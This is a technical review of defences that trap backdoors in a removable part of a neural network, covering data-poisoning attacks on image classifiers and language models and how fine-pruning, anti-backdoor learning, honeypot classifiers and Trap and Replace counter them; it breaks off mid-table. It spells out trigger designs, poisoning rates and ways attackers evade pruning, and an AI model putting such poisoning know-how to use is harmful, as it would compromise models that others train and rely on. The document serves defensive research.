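# Trapping backdoors in a removable part of a neural network

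## Backdoors and the case for giving them a place to go

A backdoor in a neural network is a learned link from a trigger in the input to an output that an attacker chose. Without the trigger, the network behaves as its owner expects. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a classifier of American street signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. An owner who tested the classifier on held-out photographs would have missed the backdoor, because none of the photographs showed the sticker.

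Most defences try to keep the network from learning such a link, or to find and erase it afterwards. A smaller group lets the network learn the backdoor but tries to control where it forms. The defender arranges the training so that the backdoor forms in one part of the network, called the trap, and later retrains that part from scratch, ignores it or deletes it. The stem is the part that the defender keeps and wants free of the backdoor.

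### A white square and 5,000 airplanes

An attacker can plant a backdoor without touching the network, by altering some of the data on which somebody else will train it. This method is known as poisoning. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. They took 5,000 of these from classes other than "airplane", stamped a small white square on each and changed the label to "airplane". They then trained an ordinary image classifier on the whole set. It correctly classified 88.87% of untouched test images, compared with 89.81% after the same training on clean data. When they stamped the square on test images, the classifier labelled 96.91% of them "airplane".

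The white square is the trigger, and "airplane" is the target label, the class that the attacker wants the model to assign to triggered inputs. The poisoning rate, the share of training examples that the attacker has altered, is 10%. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on test inputs without a trigger, is 88.87%. The attack success rate, the share of triggered test inputs that the model assigns to the target label, is 96.91%. A defender wants high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate.

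*Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the attack as a function G that adds the trigger to an input. The attacker replaces a training pair (x, y) with (G(x), y_t), where y_t is the target label, and later applies the same G to any input they want the network to classify as y_t. G can be almost any change to the input. For images, it may blend a faint pattern over the whole picture or warp the picture slightly. For text, *Setting the Trap* (Tang, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used the meaningless word "bb" in one experiment and rewrote sentences in the style of the Bible in another.

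Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, drop images that already belong to the target class before they compute attack success. If the target class is airplane, a network that labels an airplane with a white square on it "airplane" is simply correct, and the attack has not succeeded. If they kept such images, a perfect classifier would show an attack success rate of 10% on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are of equal size.

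The example above is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker changes the labels of the poisoned examples. Anyone who sees a frog labelled "airplane" can tell that the label is wrong. A clean-label attack leaves the labels correct. The attacker puts the trigger only on images of real airplanes and relies on the network learning the trigger instead of the wings and fuselage. Some attackers also add noise that makes the real features harder to learn, as Wang and colleagues describe. A clean-label attacker has fewer images to work with, because they must all come from the target class. In *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Zhao and Wressnegger (2025) poisoned half of the target class in CIFAR-10, which came to 2,500 images, or 5% of the training set.

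All three of the image papers just named that train on poisoned data use a 10% poisoning rate by default for dirty-label attacks. This is a high rate, which is convenient for experiments because the backdoor takes hold reliably. Results at 10% do not automatically carry over to a weaker attacker who can slip only a few pictures into a large collection.

### What the defender controls

Defences with a trap assume that the defender trains the network themselves, on data they have gathered from sources they cannot vouch for, such as the open internet or users' uploads. The defender chooses the architecture, the loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) and the training schedule, while the attacker chooses some of the data. In the setting of Zhu and colleagues, the attacker does not know the architecture, and the defender does not know whether any of the data are poisoned. A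 usable defence must therefore do little harm when the data are clean.

Gu and colleagues pointed out that the ideal backdoor would be a second network beside the first, which only detects the trigger and overrides the first network's answer when the trigger is present. Their attacker could not add one because the user fixes the architecture, and so had to put both jobs in a single set of weights. A defender who runs the training can change the architecture to add a trap. The trap is roughly that second network, except that the defender puts it there and knows where it is.

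Some defenders have a clean holdout set, a small set of examples known to be unpoisoned. Wang and colleagues use 2,500 images on CIFAR-10, 5% of the training set, and argue that most developers must collect some trusted examples anyway to test their model before release. This is reasonable for photographs of common objects, but less clearly so when checking an example takes an expert or when the trigger is invisible to the person checking. Tang and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues don't use a clean holdout set.

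A trap cannot help someone who downloads a finished model, because it works by steering training, which is already over. That person may have a few clean examples but never sees the training data, and whoever trained the model may have set its weights by hand. Wang and colleagues name this case as a limitation of their method, but reply that many developers train their own models because they have unusual hardware, a large internal data set, or training techniques that outsiders lack. *TimeGuard* (2026), which presents a defence for forecasting models, groups defences by whether they act before, during or after training, or when the model is in use. Traps belong to the training stage, even when the last step, such as cutting off the trap, comes after training.

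### Why cleaning up afterwards is hard

A defender who controls training could still train the network as usual and then repair it. The repair that takes the least computation is fine-tuning, which means briefly continuing training on clean examples. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) explained in *Fine-Pruning* why this can fail. In the backdoored networks they examined, the neurons that responded to the trigger were mostly silent on clean inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, changes a neuron's weights only if some example activates it. Fine-tuning on clean examples therefore leaves the weights that produce the backdoor nearly unchanged.

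Their measurements were more mixed than the explanation suggests. Fine-tuning cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0% on a face recogniser, but only from 77% to 43.5% on a speech recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% on a traffic-sign detector. (The traffic-sign attacker needed only a wrong answer, which is easier to get than a chosen one.) The result also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. When Wu and Wang gave the defender 500 clean CIFAR-10 images and used a low learning rate, an attack that blends a random pattern into the image still succeeded 47.17% of the time. Doubling the rate reduced that to 10.20%, but clean accuracy then fell by an average of 7.04 points across six attacks, twice the loss at the lower rate. Fine-tuning can therefore remove a backdoor, but with few clean examples, the settings that remove it tend to damage the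 rest of the network too.

Pruning, the deletion of selected neurons, targets the backdoor more directly, but the defender must first find the right neurons. Fine-pruning, the method of Liu and colleagues, treats neurons with low activity on clean examples as suspect. The defender records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer on these examples, deletes the least active first, and stops when accuracy begins to fall. The defender then fine-tunes the network to recover the lost accuracy. Attack success fell to 2% on the speech recogniser and 28.8% on the traffic-sign detector.

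Pruning depends on the trigger and the task using different neurons, but Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker who controls the training can make them share neurons. The attacker first prunes the neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, trains the backdoor into those that remain, and then restores the pruned neurons as decoys. On a face recogniser prepared this way, pruning alone reduced clean accuracy to below 23% before it removed the backdoor. Fine-tuning still worked, because the neurons that carried the backdoor were now active on clean inputs and their weights could change.

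In adversarial neuron pruning, which Wu and Wang introduced three years later, the defender instead scales each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a limited fraction, choosing the changes that most increase the error on clean images. Backdoored networks break down sooner than clean ones under these changes, and most of their wrong answers are the target label, even though no image carries the trigger. The defender then learns a mask over the neurons that keeps accuracy high with and without the changes, and deletes the neurons with low mask values. ResNet-18, the network used in these experiments, has 4,810 neurons compared with 11 million weights, so 500 images can be enough to choose which neurons to delete. Attack success fell below 1% for five of the six attacks, and clean accuracy dropped by an average of 1.47 percentage points.

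Both methods did worse in later comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested adversarial neuron pruning on a smaller network, with 2,500 clean images. It left an average attack success rate of 12.70% over ten attacks, and 33.42% for the worst of them, while average clean accuracy dropped from 88.54% to 79.08%. For fine-pruning, Zhu and colleagues report an average attack success rate of 20.81% over ten attacks they chose themselves. Both groups were proposing rival methods, so their results call for some caution. But Wang and colleagues tuned the main setting of adversarial neuron pruning, and their result was still much worse than the original one.

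The remaining repair is to discard weights and train them again. Retraining only the last few layers on clean data can fail completely. In one test by Wang and colleagues on a normally trained network, the attack still succeeded 99.99% of the time after this retraining, because the earlier layers had also learned the backdoor. Retraining every layer from scratch would certainly remove the backdoor, but the defender has only 2,500 trusted images, compared with the 50,000 used in the original training, and a network trained from scratch on so few will perform poorly.

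*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that repaired networks can retain features of the backdoor even when the attack success rate is very low, and that an attacker who can only query the repaired network can use those features to reactivate the backdoor. A low attack success rate is therefore not enough to show that a backdoor has been removed, and this also applies to a stem trained together with a trap.

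### The argument for a trap

Wang and colleagues attribute these difficulties to ordinary training, which lets poisoned examples affect any neuron, so a defender looking for the damage afterwards has to search the whole network. Deciding the location of the damage in advance would make this search unnecessary. Whether this is possible depends on five premises.

1. The backdoor is easier to learn than the task. To answer "airplane" whenever a white square appears, a network need only detect the square, while telling airplanes from birds takes a good deal more. Zhao and Wressnegger accept this as the general case. They also find that some clean examples end up with a loss as low as that of poisoned ones, so the two groups overlap.

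2. The defender can build an easy route that the backdoor will take. Ease of learning alone does not guarantee this. The main network has ample capacity to learn the trigger along with the task, which is how ordinary backdoors come about, and something in the design must make the trap the likelier place.

3. The rest of the network stays clean. Two parts of a network can learn the same link. A trap that responds perfectly to the trigger is therefore no evidence that the stem ignores it, and each design needs some means of keeping the backdoor out of the stem as well as drawing it into the trap.

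4. Removal costs little. The trap will pick up some of the ordinary task along with the backdoor, and that knowledge may go when the trap goes. A replacement needs clean data. The defender also pays when the training set was clean from the start, having had no way to tell.

5. All this holds when the attacker knows about the trap. The attacker picks the trigger, and so has a say in how easy it is to learn. A trigger that nothing in the network can learn is useless to them, however. They need one that is too hard for the trap and still within reach of the stem.

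The defence fails if any one premise is false, but some failures are much easier to notice than others. A defender with trusted test examples can measure how much removal lowers clean accuracy. The same defender will probably not notice if the stem has learned the backdoor, because measuring attack success requires the trigger, which only the attacker has outside the laboratory. The third premise therefore needs the strongest support from experiments, where the researcher planted the backdoor and can test for it.

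### Replacing, discounting and deleting

The main designs differ in what the defender does with the trap once it has learned the backdoor. Trap and Replace, by Wang and colleagues, uses the last few layers of an image classifier as the trap, then resets them and retrains them on the clean holdout set. Tang and colleagues attach a small honeypot classifier to the lower layers of a language model. When the honeypot confidently predicts an example's given label, the defender treats the example as suspect and gives it little or no weight in training the main classifier. Trapping and Removing, by Zhu and colleagues, trains a shallow branch alongside the main network and deletes the branch when training ends.

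These choices rely on different assumptions. Replacement retrains the final layers from scratch, but it needs clean data and cannot help if the backdoor has reached the layers below. Discounting needs no clean data, but it works only as well as the honeypot classifier can tell poisoned examples from easy clean ones, and the main classifier loses every easy clean example that the honeypot misjudges. Deletion is the simplest step but has the strictest requirements for the stem, which must already be free of the backdoor and good at the task when the branch is removed, because there is no retraining to fix either problem.

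## Why networks learn a backdoor by the easiest route

A trap can draw in a backdoor only if the backdoor is easier to learn than the task. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) compared the two in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*. For each of nine attacks, they poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10, trained a small image classifier on the result, and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean examples separately. With every attack, the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster over the first few epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data) than the loss on clean examples, which fell steadily. With six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned examples was almost zero after two epochs.

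The three slower attacks were SIG, which lays a wave pattern over the image, and FC and LBA, which use optimisation to find triggers that act on a network's internal features. Li and colleagues argue that an attacker needs the backdoor to be learned quickly, because a trigger that is hard to learn gives a weak backdoor or forces the attacker to poison more of the data. Their results only partly support this. FC was the weakest of the nine attacks, with a success rate of 88.52%, but SIG and LBA both succeeded more than 99% of the time even though the network learned them more slowly than usual.

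The loss on poisoned examples also fell more slowly at a poisoning rate of 1% than at 5% or 10%. But four of six attacks reached a success rate of nearly 100% when only 0.5% of the training set, or 250 images, carried the trigger.

### Finding poisoned examples by their loss

Li and colleagues used this difference in speed to build a defence called anti-backdoor learning. Without a trap, the whole network learns the backdoor, and the defender then makes the network unlearn it.

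For the first 20 epochs, the defender replaces each example's loss ℓ with sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where γ is a threshold of 0.5. Training lowers the loss as usual while it is above 0.5, but pushes it back up when it falls below 0.5 because the sign flips. The loss on clean examples tends to stay near the threshold, while the loss on poisoned examples falls so quickly that it drops below it. The defender then sets aside the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, which is 500 images on CIFAR-10. After 60 epochs of ordinary training to recover accuracy, the defender raises the loss on those 500 images for the last 20 epochs.

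About 4,500 poisoned images remain in the training set, but they all rely on the same link from trigger to target label, so breaking the link on 500 images breaks it on the rest. Against BadNets, which stamps a small fixed pattern on each image, attack success fell from 100% to 3.04%. Deleting the 500 images and retraining from scratch left attack success at 100%, because the remaining poisoned images were enough to plant the backdoor again. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning cut the average attack success rate from 97.73% to 7.69%, and clean accuracy was slightly higher than without a defence.

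The threshold is essential. When Li and colleagues trained without it for 20 epochs and picked out the 1% of examples with the lowest loss, only 26% of these were poisoned on CIFAR-10 and 21% on a subset of ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. Picking at random would have given 10%. With the threshold, the figure was 100% on both. By the twentieth epoch of ordinary training, many clean examples also have a low loss, so the early gap between clean and poisoned examples has largely closed. Some poisoned examples also keep a high loss, even if the average for poisoned examples is low. Missing these can matter, since some attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images.

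The Blend attack mixes a trigger pattern into the whole image. After anti-backdoor learning, it still succeeded 16.23% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 24.59% of the time on a set of German traffic signs. Li and colleagues suspect that such patterns are harder to isolate because they can also occur in clean images.

If the training set is clean, the 500 images with the lowest loss are clean too, but the defender still makes the network unlearn them. Li and colleagues found that this did little harm, lowering clean accuracy from 89.12% with normal training to 88.41%. Zhu and colleagues tested the same method on the same architecture and report a drop from 91.19% to 70.35%. They were comparing it with their own method, but the gap is too large to ignore. Low loss is a useful sign of poisoning early in training, when the defender already has reason to expect poison, but it is much less reliable as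 a general test.

### Simplicity bias

The faster learning of triggers fits simplicity bias, the tendency of ordinary training to find simple solutions before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces in a boundary that separates the classes as well as that feature allows. A feature that needs one straight line is simpler than one that needs a zigzag of four pieces.

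In one experiment by Shah and colleagues, each image joined a handwritten digit to a photograph. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck, so either half was enough to classify the image. The trained networks used only the digit. They did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, but shuffling the photographs made no difference. In experiments on synthetic data, networks relied on the simplest feature even when it was less predictive than the complex ones.

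A white square that always appears in the same corner is a simple feature in this sense, because a threshold on the brightness of a few pixels is almost enough to detect it. Unlike in the digit experiment, however, nine-tenths of the images in a poisoned training set carry no trigger, so the network must also learn to recognize objects such as airplanes and frogs. Simplicity bias suggests only that the network will learn the trigger early and rely on it wherever it appears.

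Clean-label attacks most resemble the digit experiment, since both the trigger and the object in the photograph indicate the correct label. The two compete, and Zhu and colleagues describe the resulting backdoor as more delicate than one planted with false labels.

One weakness of the general claim is that earlier work demonstrated the bias on partly artificial images. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, attribute this to the lack of a general and rigorous definition of a feature, and their own definition covers only networks with one hidden layer. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) cites separate evidence that networks learn functions that vary slowly with the input before functions that vary quickly. This evidence supports the general claim, but it does not show a defender how simple a particular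 trigger is.

Simplicity bias is also about what a network learns first. To build a trap, a defender needs to know where in the network that learning happens.

### What the lower layers already contain

Tang and colleagues looked for the trigger in each layer of RoBERTa-base, a twelve-layer language model already trained on a large body of general text. They used SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and poisoned 5% of the examples with either the "bb" trigger or the biblical style.

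They froze the model's weights and trained a small classifier, called a probe, on the output of one layer at a time. The probe consisted of a single transformer layer (the standard building block of such models) and an output layer. If the probe can learn to recognise something, the model layer it reads must contain the necessary information in a form that is easy to use.

Probes on layers 0 to 4 had an extremely low loss on poisoned sentences with either trigger, and a much higher loss on clean ones. When the trigger was a word, the probes on layers 1 and 4 had each fitted the poisoned sentences after 300 training steps of 32 sentences, which included about 480 poisoned examples. The lower layers were enough to recognise the trigger, but probes on them did poorly at classifying sentiment.

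Tang and colleagues explain this by what each layer represents. Earlier studies of language models found that lower layers mostly record words and phrases, while information about meaning appears higher up. A lower layer can therefore detect the word "bb" directly. A biblical rewrite has no single trigger word, but lower layers can also detect its vocabulary and phrasing. This explanation suggests that the approach might fail if the trigger depended on what a sentence means, such as any mention of a certain political event, because a lower layer could have much less to detect. None of the four kinds of trigger in their experiments depended on meaning in this way.

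A similar pattern appears with images. In a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet, probes on the lower layers could recognise a faint white square or black line but could not classify the photographs well.

A probe shows what information a layer contains, but not which part of the network would learn the backdoor if all the weights could change, because only the probe was trained in this experiment. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) offers some evidence from interventions. Editing two blocks in the early layers of a clean model with 355 million parameters was enough to insert a weak backdoor. In a separate test, freezing a single block while fine-tuning on poisoned data made the model significantly more resistant to the backdoor. Both results suggest that a few components can matter a great deal to a backdoor.

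### A shallow branch and a deep branch in competition

Zhu and colleagues tested more directly where in a network a backdoor is learned, using the shallow branch that Trapping and Removing adds to an image classifier. The branch had two layers, each with an attention step that highlights parts of the image. Its prediction was averaged with that of the original deep network to give the final prediction. Over the first few epochs, under five attacks, the shallow branch had a higher attack success rate and lower clean accuracy than the deep network.

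They then measured how strongly the training signal acted on each branch. Let p_h be the probability that the shallow branch gives to an example's label, and p_o the probability that the deep branch gives to it. The loss on the example is

L = −log(½p_h + ½p_o).

The gradient of this loss with respect to a branch's raw output scores determines how training changes those scores. For the shallow branch, the gradient's length is p_h / (p_h + p_o) times the size of the branch's own error, where p_h and p_o are the probabilities that the shallow and deep branches give the target label. For the deep branch, p_o replaces p_h in the numerator. The error of the branch that already gives the label more probability is therefore weighted more heavily. Suppose the shallow branch gives the target label 60% and the deep branch gives it 5%, with each branch spreading the rest evenly over the other nine classes.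 The shallow branch's gradient is then about five times as long, even though the deep branch has the larger error.

Before training, the ratio of the two gradients was close to 1 for both poisoned and clean examples, and the gradients pointed in almost the same direction, so neither branch started with an advantage. Over the first six epochs, the ratio on poisoned examples rose above 20 for BadNets and above 1,000 for the clean-label attacks SIG and PCBA, while on clean examples it stayed near 1. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the shallow branch fits the trigger first and leaves the deep branch almost no signal to learn it from.

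A ratio of 1,000 does not prove that the deep branch has ignored the trigger. By the formula above, the deep branch's gradient becomes very small if the branch gives the label almost no probability or is already almost certain of it. In a clean-label attack, the branch could be certain because it recognises the object. The early attack success rates are better evidence that it has ignored the trigger. The measurements also concern the output scores, so they do not directly show that the shallow branch's weights respond more strongly to triggers. Zhu and colleagues give a theoretical argument for that claim.

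Part of that argument is that poisoned examples all push the network the same way. Suppose, as an idealised case, that 13 images in a batch of 128 are poisoned (about 10%) and each image contributes a gradient of length 1. If the 13 poisoned gradients point in exactly the same direction, their sum has length 13. If the 115 clean gradients point in independent random directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum has a typical length of √115, or about 10.7. The poisoned images then have a stronger combined effect than the clean ones.

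At a poisoning rate of 1%, a batch would contain about one poisoned image, and its gradient would be small compared with the sum of the clean gradients, about 11.3. Over a full epoch on CIFAR-10, however, the 500 aligned gradients from poisoned images would add up to 500, while the 49,500 independent gradients from clean images would add up to only about 222. This fits the finding that networks learn the backdoor more slowly at a lower poisoning rate, but still learn it.

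The calculation assumes that all gradients have the same length, that the poisoned ones all point in the same direction, that the clean ones are unrelated to one another, and that none of them change as the network learns. The assumption about clean gradients is the least realistic, because pictures of airplanes share the features that let a network learn to recognise them. If the average cosine similarity between clean gradients (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) were only 0.004, the length of their sum would also be about 13. The example shows why a consistent trigger has more influence than its share of the data would suggest, but not how large that influence will be in a real network.

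### An early lead that does not last

The shallow branch's advantage is temporary because, as Zhu and colleagues note, the deep branch will eventually learn the backdoor too unless something stops it. When they trained both branches to the end without the extra losses that keep them apart, the deep branch had an average attack success rate of 90.79% over five attacks, so adding an easy route was not enough to protect the stem. Much of the design of Trapping and Removing is meant to preserve the difference between the branches that appears in the first few epochs.

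Whether a network learns the backdoor before its main task also depends on its weights when training starts. Li and colleagues measured the backdoor's speed advantage in image classifiers that began with random weights. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned language models that had already learned from general text, the models learned the sentiment task before the backdoor, probably because their upper layers already represented much of what the task required. *Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* bases a defence on this order, restricting training so that the model learns the task and stops before it learns the backdoor.

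Anti-backdoor learning fails under these conditions. When Tang and colleagues applied it to a language model, only between 2.1% and 15.6% of the examples it isolated were poisoned, depending on the threshold and the number of epochs. Precision was lowest after one epoch, when nearly all the examples with the smallest loss were clean. After unlearning, attacks with a trigger word or sentence still succeeded between 67% and 91% of the time.

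This is consistent with the probing experiment. A pretrained network as a whole may learn the task more easily than the trigger, even though a small classifier given only the lower layers' output learns the trigger more easily. Which is easier depends on the part of the network and on what it has already learned. A defender who fine-tunes a language model therefore has good reason to attach the trap to the lower layers, which carry little information about meaning.

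Fine-tuning may have another advantage for the defender. Zhu and colleagues compared the internal features of poisoned CIFAR-10 images in two copies of the same network, one pretrained on ImageNet and one started from random weights. The poisoned images formed a fairly isolated group in the pretrained copy but were mixed in with the clean images in the other. They therefore argue that defences designed for language models will work less well when training starts from scratch. The evidence is limited to one attack and to two-dimensional maps of the features, which can distort distances, but it is a reason not to assume that a design tested on fine-tuning will work equally well from scratch.

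Complex triggers are harder to capture in either branch. WaNet warps each image slightly, and the Dynamic attack gives each image its own trigger. In the versions that Zhu and colleagues used, the attacker adds triggers to a further 20% of the images for WaNet, or 10% for Dynamic, and leaves their labels correct. A warped image may then belong to any class, so the network has to learn something more specific than "warped means airplane". These extra images may account for much of the difficulty. Li and colleagues prepared the Dynamic attack differently, using a ready-made trigger generator, and its loss fell almost to zero within two epochs.

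With the complete Trapping and Removing defence, shallow branches of one, two or three blocks all kept the success rate of BadNets and Blend at or below 0.01%. Against WaNet, two blocks reduced attack success to 1.33%, but one block left it at 81.71% and three blocks at 80.41%. Removing the attention step from the two-block branch raised it to 81.41%. The Dynamic attack also succeeded most of the time against every version except the standard one. A branch that is too small cannot capture these triggers reliably, while a larger one captures them but becomes so confident that the rule for weighting the branches passes the poisoned examples back to the deep network. Clean accuracy under WaNet stayed between 88.00% and 88.90% in all four versions, so measuring it would not have revealed either problem.

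## Retraining a poisoned classification head

Trap and Replace puts the trap in the last few layers of an image classifier. Every image first passes through the lower layers, called the stem, which can easily detect many triggers and so could learn the backdoor themselves. Trap and Replace tries to prevent this by also training the stem, while the network learns to classify images, to produce features from which a separate part of the network can reconstruct those images.

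### The two stages

In the first stage, the network has three parts. The stem turns an image x into a set of features. The classification head, which is the trap, turns these features into a score for each class, and a reconstruction head turns the same features back into an image, x̂. The defender trains all three together on the full training set, including any poisoned examples, to minimise

L = L_clf + λ₁ · (‖x̂ − x‖₂ + λ₂ · TV(x̂)).

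L_clf is the ordinary classification loss. The term ‖x̂ − x‖₂ measures how far the redrawn image is from the original, pixel by pixel. TV is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so penalises grainy images. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ weight the redrawing and smoothness terms, respectively. Wang and colleagues use λ₁ = 10 and λ₂ = 0.1.

In the second stage, the defender discards the reconstruction head, resets the classification head to random weights and retrains it on the clean holdout set while keeping the stem frozen. The holdout set is small enough for the head to memorise, so the defender uses two standard methods to reduce memorisation. Dropout randomly switches off half of the head's activations at each training step, and label smoothing trains the head towards slightly less than full confidence in the correct label. The finished classifier has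 the same architecture as an ordinary one.

### Why redrawing images might protect the stem

If a poisoned photograph of an automobile is labelled "airplane", an ordinary network can predict this label from the trigger alone. The classification loss does not train the lower layers to keep any information about the wheels or the windscreen, so they may produce the same features for this image as for a real airplane. Replacing the head would then not remove the backdoor, because a new head trained on clean examples would also classify the image as an airplane.

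The reconstruction head can redraw an automobile only if the stem's features record its shape and colours, so the reconstruction loss penalizes the stem for discarding them. A new classification head trained on clean automobiles can learn to use these features, which will also be present when an automobile carries a trigger. The original classification head is trained only to classify, so Wang and colleagues expect the link from the trigger to "airplane" to form there.

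This reasoning is incomplete because the reconstruction loss rewards the stem for keeping information about the automobile but does not penalise it for adding features that indicate an airplane. The stem's output has room for both. Based on the layer sizes that *Wide Residual Networks* (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) gives for this type of network, the output on CIFAR-10 is an 8 × 8 grid with 64 numbers at each position, or 4,096 in total, while the image has only 3,072 (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether reconstruction keeps the backdoor out of the stem.

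### Results against ten attacks

Wang and colleagues tested the method on three data sets, with 10% of the training examples poisoned. They used WRN-16-1, a small residual network, for CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs). For ImageNet-12, which contains larger photographs in twelve classes, they used the bigger ResNet-34 and raised the clean holdout set from 5% to 10% of the training set.

Eight of the ten attacks were dirty-label. Two were versions of BadNets, with a white square or a small grid as the trigger, and a third was Blend. The ℓ0-invisible and ℓ2-invisible attacks make hard-to-see changes. The Smooth attack uses a trigger without the fine-grained traces that many others leave, and two Trojan attacks add a square or a watermark. The two clean-label attacks were SIG and the label-consistent attack, which combines a simple patch with noise that obscures the real object. The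 experiments used nine of the ten attacks on GTSRB and four on ImageNet-12, because some attacks are difficult to reproduce on these data sets.

| Data set | Attacks | Average attack success, no defence | Average attack success, Trap and Replace | Average clean accuracy, no defence | Average clean accuracy, Trap and Replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 97.95% | 4.75% | 88.54% | 82.93% |
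| GTSRB | 9 | 97.94% | 1.41% | 96.38% | 95.23% |
| ImageNet-12 | 4 | 96.21% | 6.21% | 74.50% | 72.03% |

These are the averages that Wang and colleagues print, but the two CIFAR-10 averages without the defence do not match the individual results. The ten attack success rates average 98.23%, and the ten clean accuracies average 88.88%. The defence therefore lowers clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 5.95 percentage points, slightly more than the 5.61 that the printed averages imply.

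A classifier can have an attack success rate of a few per cent even if none of the backdoor remains. One with 82.93% clean accuracy gets about 17% of ordinary images wrong. If its errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would label about 1.9% of the images from other classes "airplane" without any trigger. The 0.74% for the ℓ2-invisible attack is below this level, but the 10.59% for Blend and 12.66% for the Trojan watermark are well above it.

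On ImageNet-12, clean accuracy fell by between 1.5 and 7.5 points under three of the four attacks. Under SIG, it rose from 71.67% to 77.33%, so the average understates the usual loss. Wang and colleagues do not explain this rise. They also report higher average clean accuracy than anti-backdoor learning, but only because of SIG. Over the other three attacks, anti-backdoor learning averaged 72.09% and Trap and Replace 70.27%.

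### Where other defences did better

On CIFAR-10, Trap and Replace had the lowest attack success rate of the five defences in the main comparison for six of the ten attacks. Adversarial neuron pruning had lower rates against Blend (5.62%) and the label-consistent attack (1.02%), and anti-backdoor learning had a lower rate against the Trojan square (3.16%, compared with 6.54% for Trap and Replace).

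Other defenses most clearly outperformed Trap and Replace against the Trojan watermark attack. Implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning (I-BAU) uses clean examples to make a trained network unlearn possible triggers. It reduced attack success to 4.55% and kept clean accuracy at 85.30%, compared with 12.66% and 79.97% for Trap and Replace. Anti-backdoor learning also did better on both measures, although it uses no clean examples. On the other two data sets, it also had lower attack success than Trap and Replace against the same attack, with 0.55% compared with 7.06% on GTSRB and 3.26% compared with 7.52% on ImageNet-12.

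On CIFAR-10, I-BAU was the strongest competing defense on average, with an attack success rate of 9.79% and clean accuracy of 79.79%. The largest improvement that Wang and colleagues advertise, 20.57 percentage points, is over I-BAU against the Smooth attack. Neural attention distillation, a competing defense that extends fine-tuning, reduced that attack's success rate to 15.68%, so their lead over the best existing result was 11.45 points.

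In the main experiments, no attack succeeded more than 12.66% of the time against Trap and Replace, whereas each rival defense failed badly at least once. With I-BAU, the Smooth attack still succeeded 24.80% of the time on CIFAR-10, and clean accuracy fell to 67.93%. With anti-backdoor learning, the ℓ2-invisible attack succeeded 100% of the time on GTSRB. These worst-case results favor Trap and Replace more than its best results do, and they matter to a defender who does not know which attack to expect. However, its worst losses of clean accuracy were larger than the average suggests, at more than nine points under each of the two Trojan attacks on CIFAR-10.

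The comparison was reasonably fair to the rival methods. Wang and colleagues tuned adversarial neuron pruning for the small network, and they also tuned I-BAU after finding that its original settings worked poorly there. They could not get acceptable results from either method on ImageNet-12, so they compared Trap and Replace with only two rivals on that dataset.

They also varied the poisoning rate for four of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Attack success changed little between poisoning rates of 5% and 20% for Blend, Smooth and the ℓ2-invisible attack. It rose from 7.61% to 14.28% for the Trojan watermark, and I-BAU did better against that attack at every rate. They did not test rates below 5%, where an attacker would alter fewer than 2,500 images.

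Zhu and colleagues describe Trap and Replace in one sentence but leave it out of the ten defences they compare with their own. Their experiments could have provided an independent check, because they used CIFAR-10, the same small network and a 10% poisoning rate, and gave two other defences clean holdout sets of 5%. Comparing the two papers' results is not a good substitute, because the attacks differed in strength. SIG succeeded 99.93% of the time against Wang and colleagues' undefended network, but only 70.50% of the time against Zhu and colleagues' undefended network.

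### What reconstruction contributes

Wang and colleagues left out one stage at a time to test whether both were necessary. Without reconstruction, the method amounts to retraining the last few layers of a normally trained network, and the ℓ2-invisible attack still succeeded 99.99% of the time, compared with an average of 0.72% over three runs with reconstruction.

Reconstruction made less difference against the other three attacks in this test, because replacing the head had already removed part of the backdoor. Replacing the head alone left the Trojan watermark at 51.87%, the label-consistent attack at 45.81% and SIG at 26.96%. Adding reconstruction reduced these to 12.01%, 5.37% and 0.01%. The trigger evidently affects how much of a backdoor forms in the stem during ordinary training.

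Reconstruction without replacement gave almost no protection. All four attacks then succeeded more than 92% of the time, as expected from the design if the original head has learned the backdoor.

Replacing the head usually lowers clean accuracy, but under SIG, one of the two clean-label attacks, it raised clean accuracy from 81.10% to 82.99%. The amount of poison may explain this. Wang and colleagues state that they altered 5,000 CIFAR-10 images in every attack, which for a clean-label attack is the whole target class. If so, every airplane in the poisoned data carried the trigger, and the network could learn what an untriggered airplane looks like only in the second stage. However, the undefended network reached 89.27% clean accuracy under SIG, which would be hard if it had never trained on an untriggered airplane. They may therefore have used fewer poisoned images for the clean-label attacks.

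The strength of the reconstruction loss matters as much as its presence. Wang and colleagues varied λ₁ under the ℓ2-invisible attack and kept λ₂ at 0.1:

| λ₁ | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Mean squared reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 85.08% | not applicable |
| 1 | 53.77% | 83.70% | 0.0145 |
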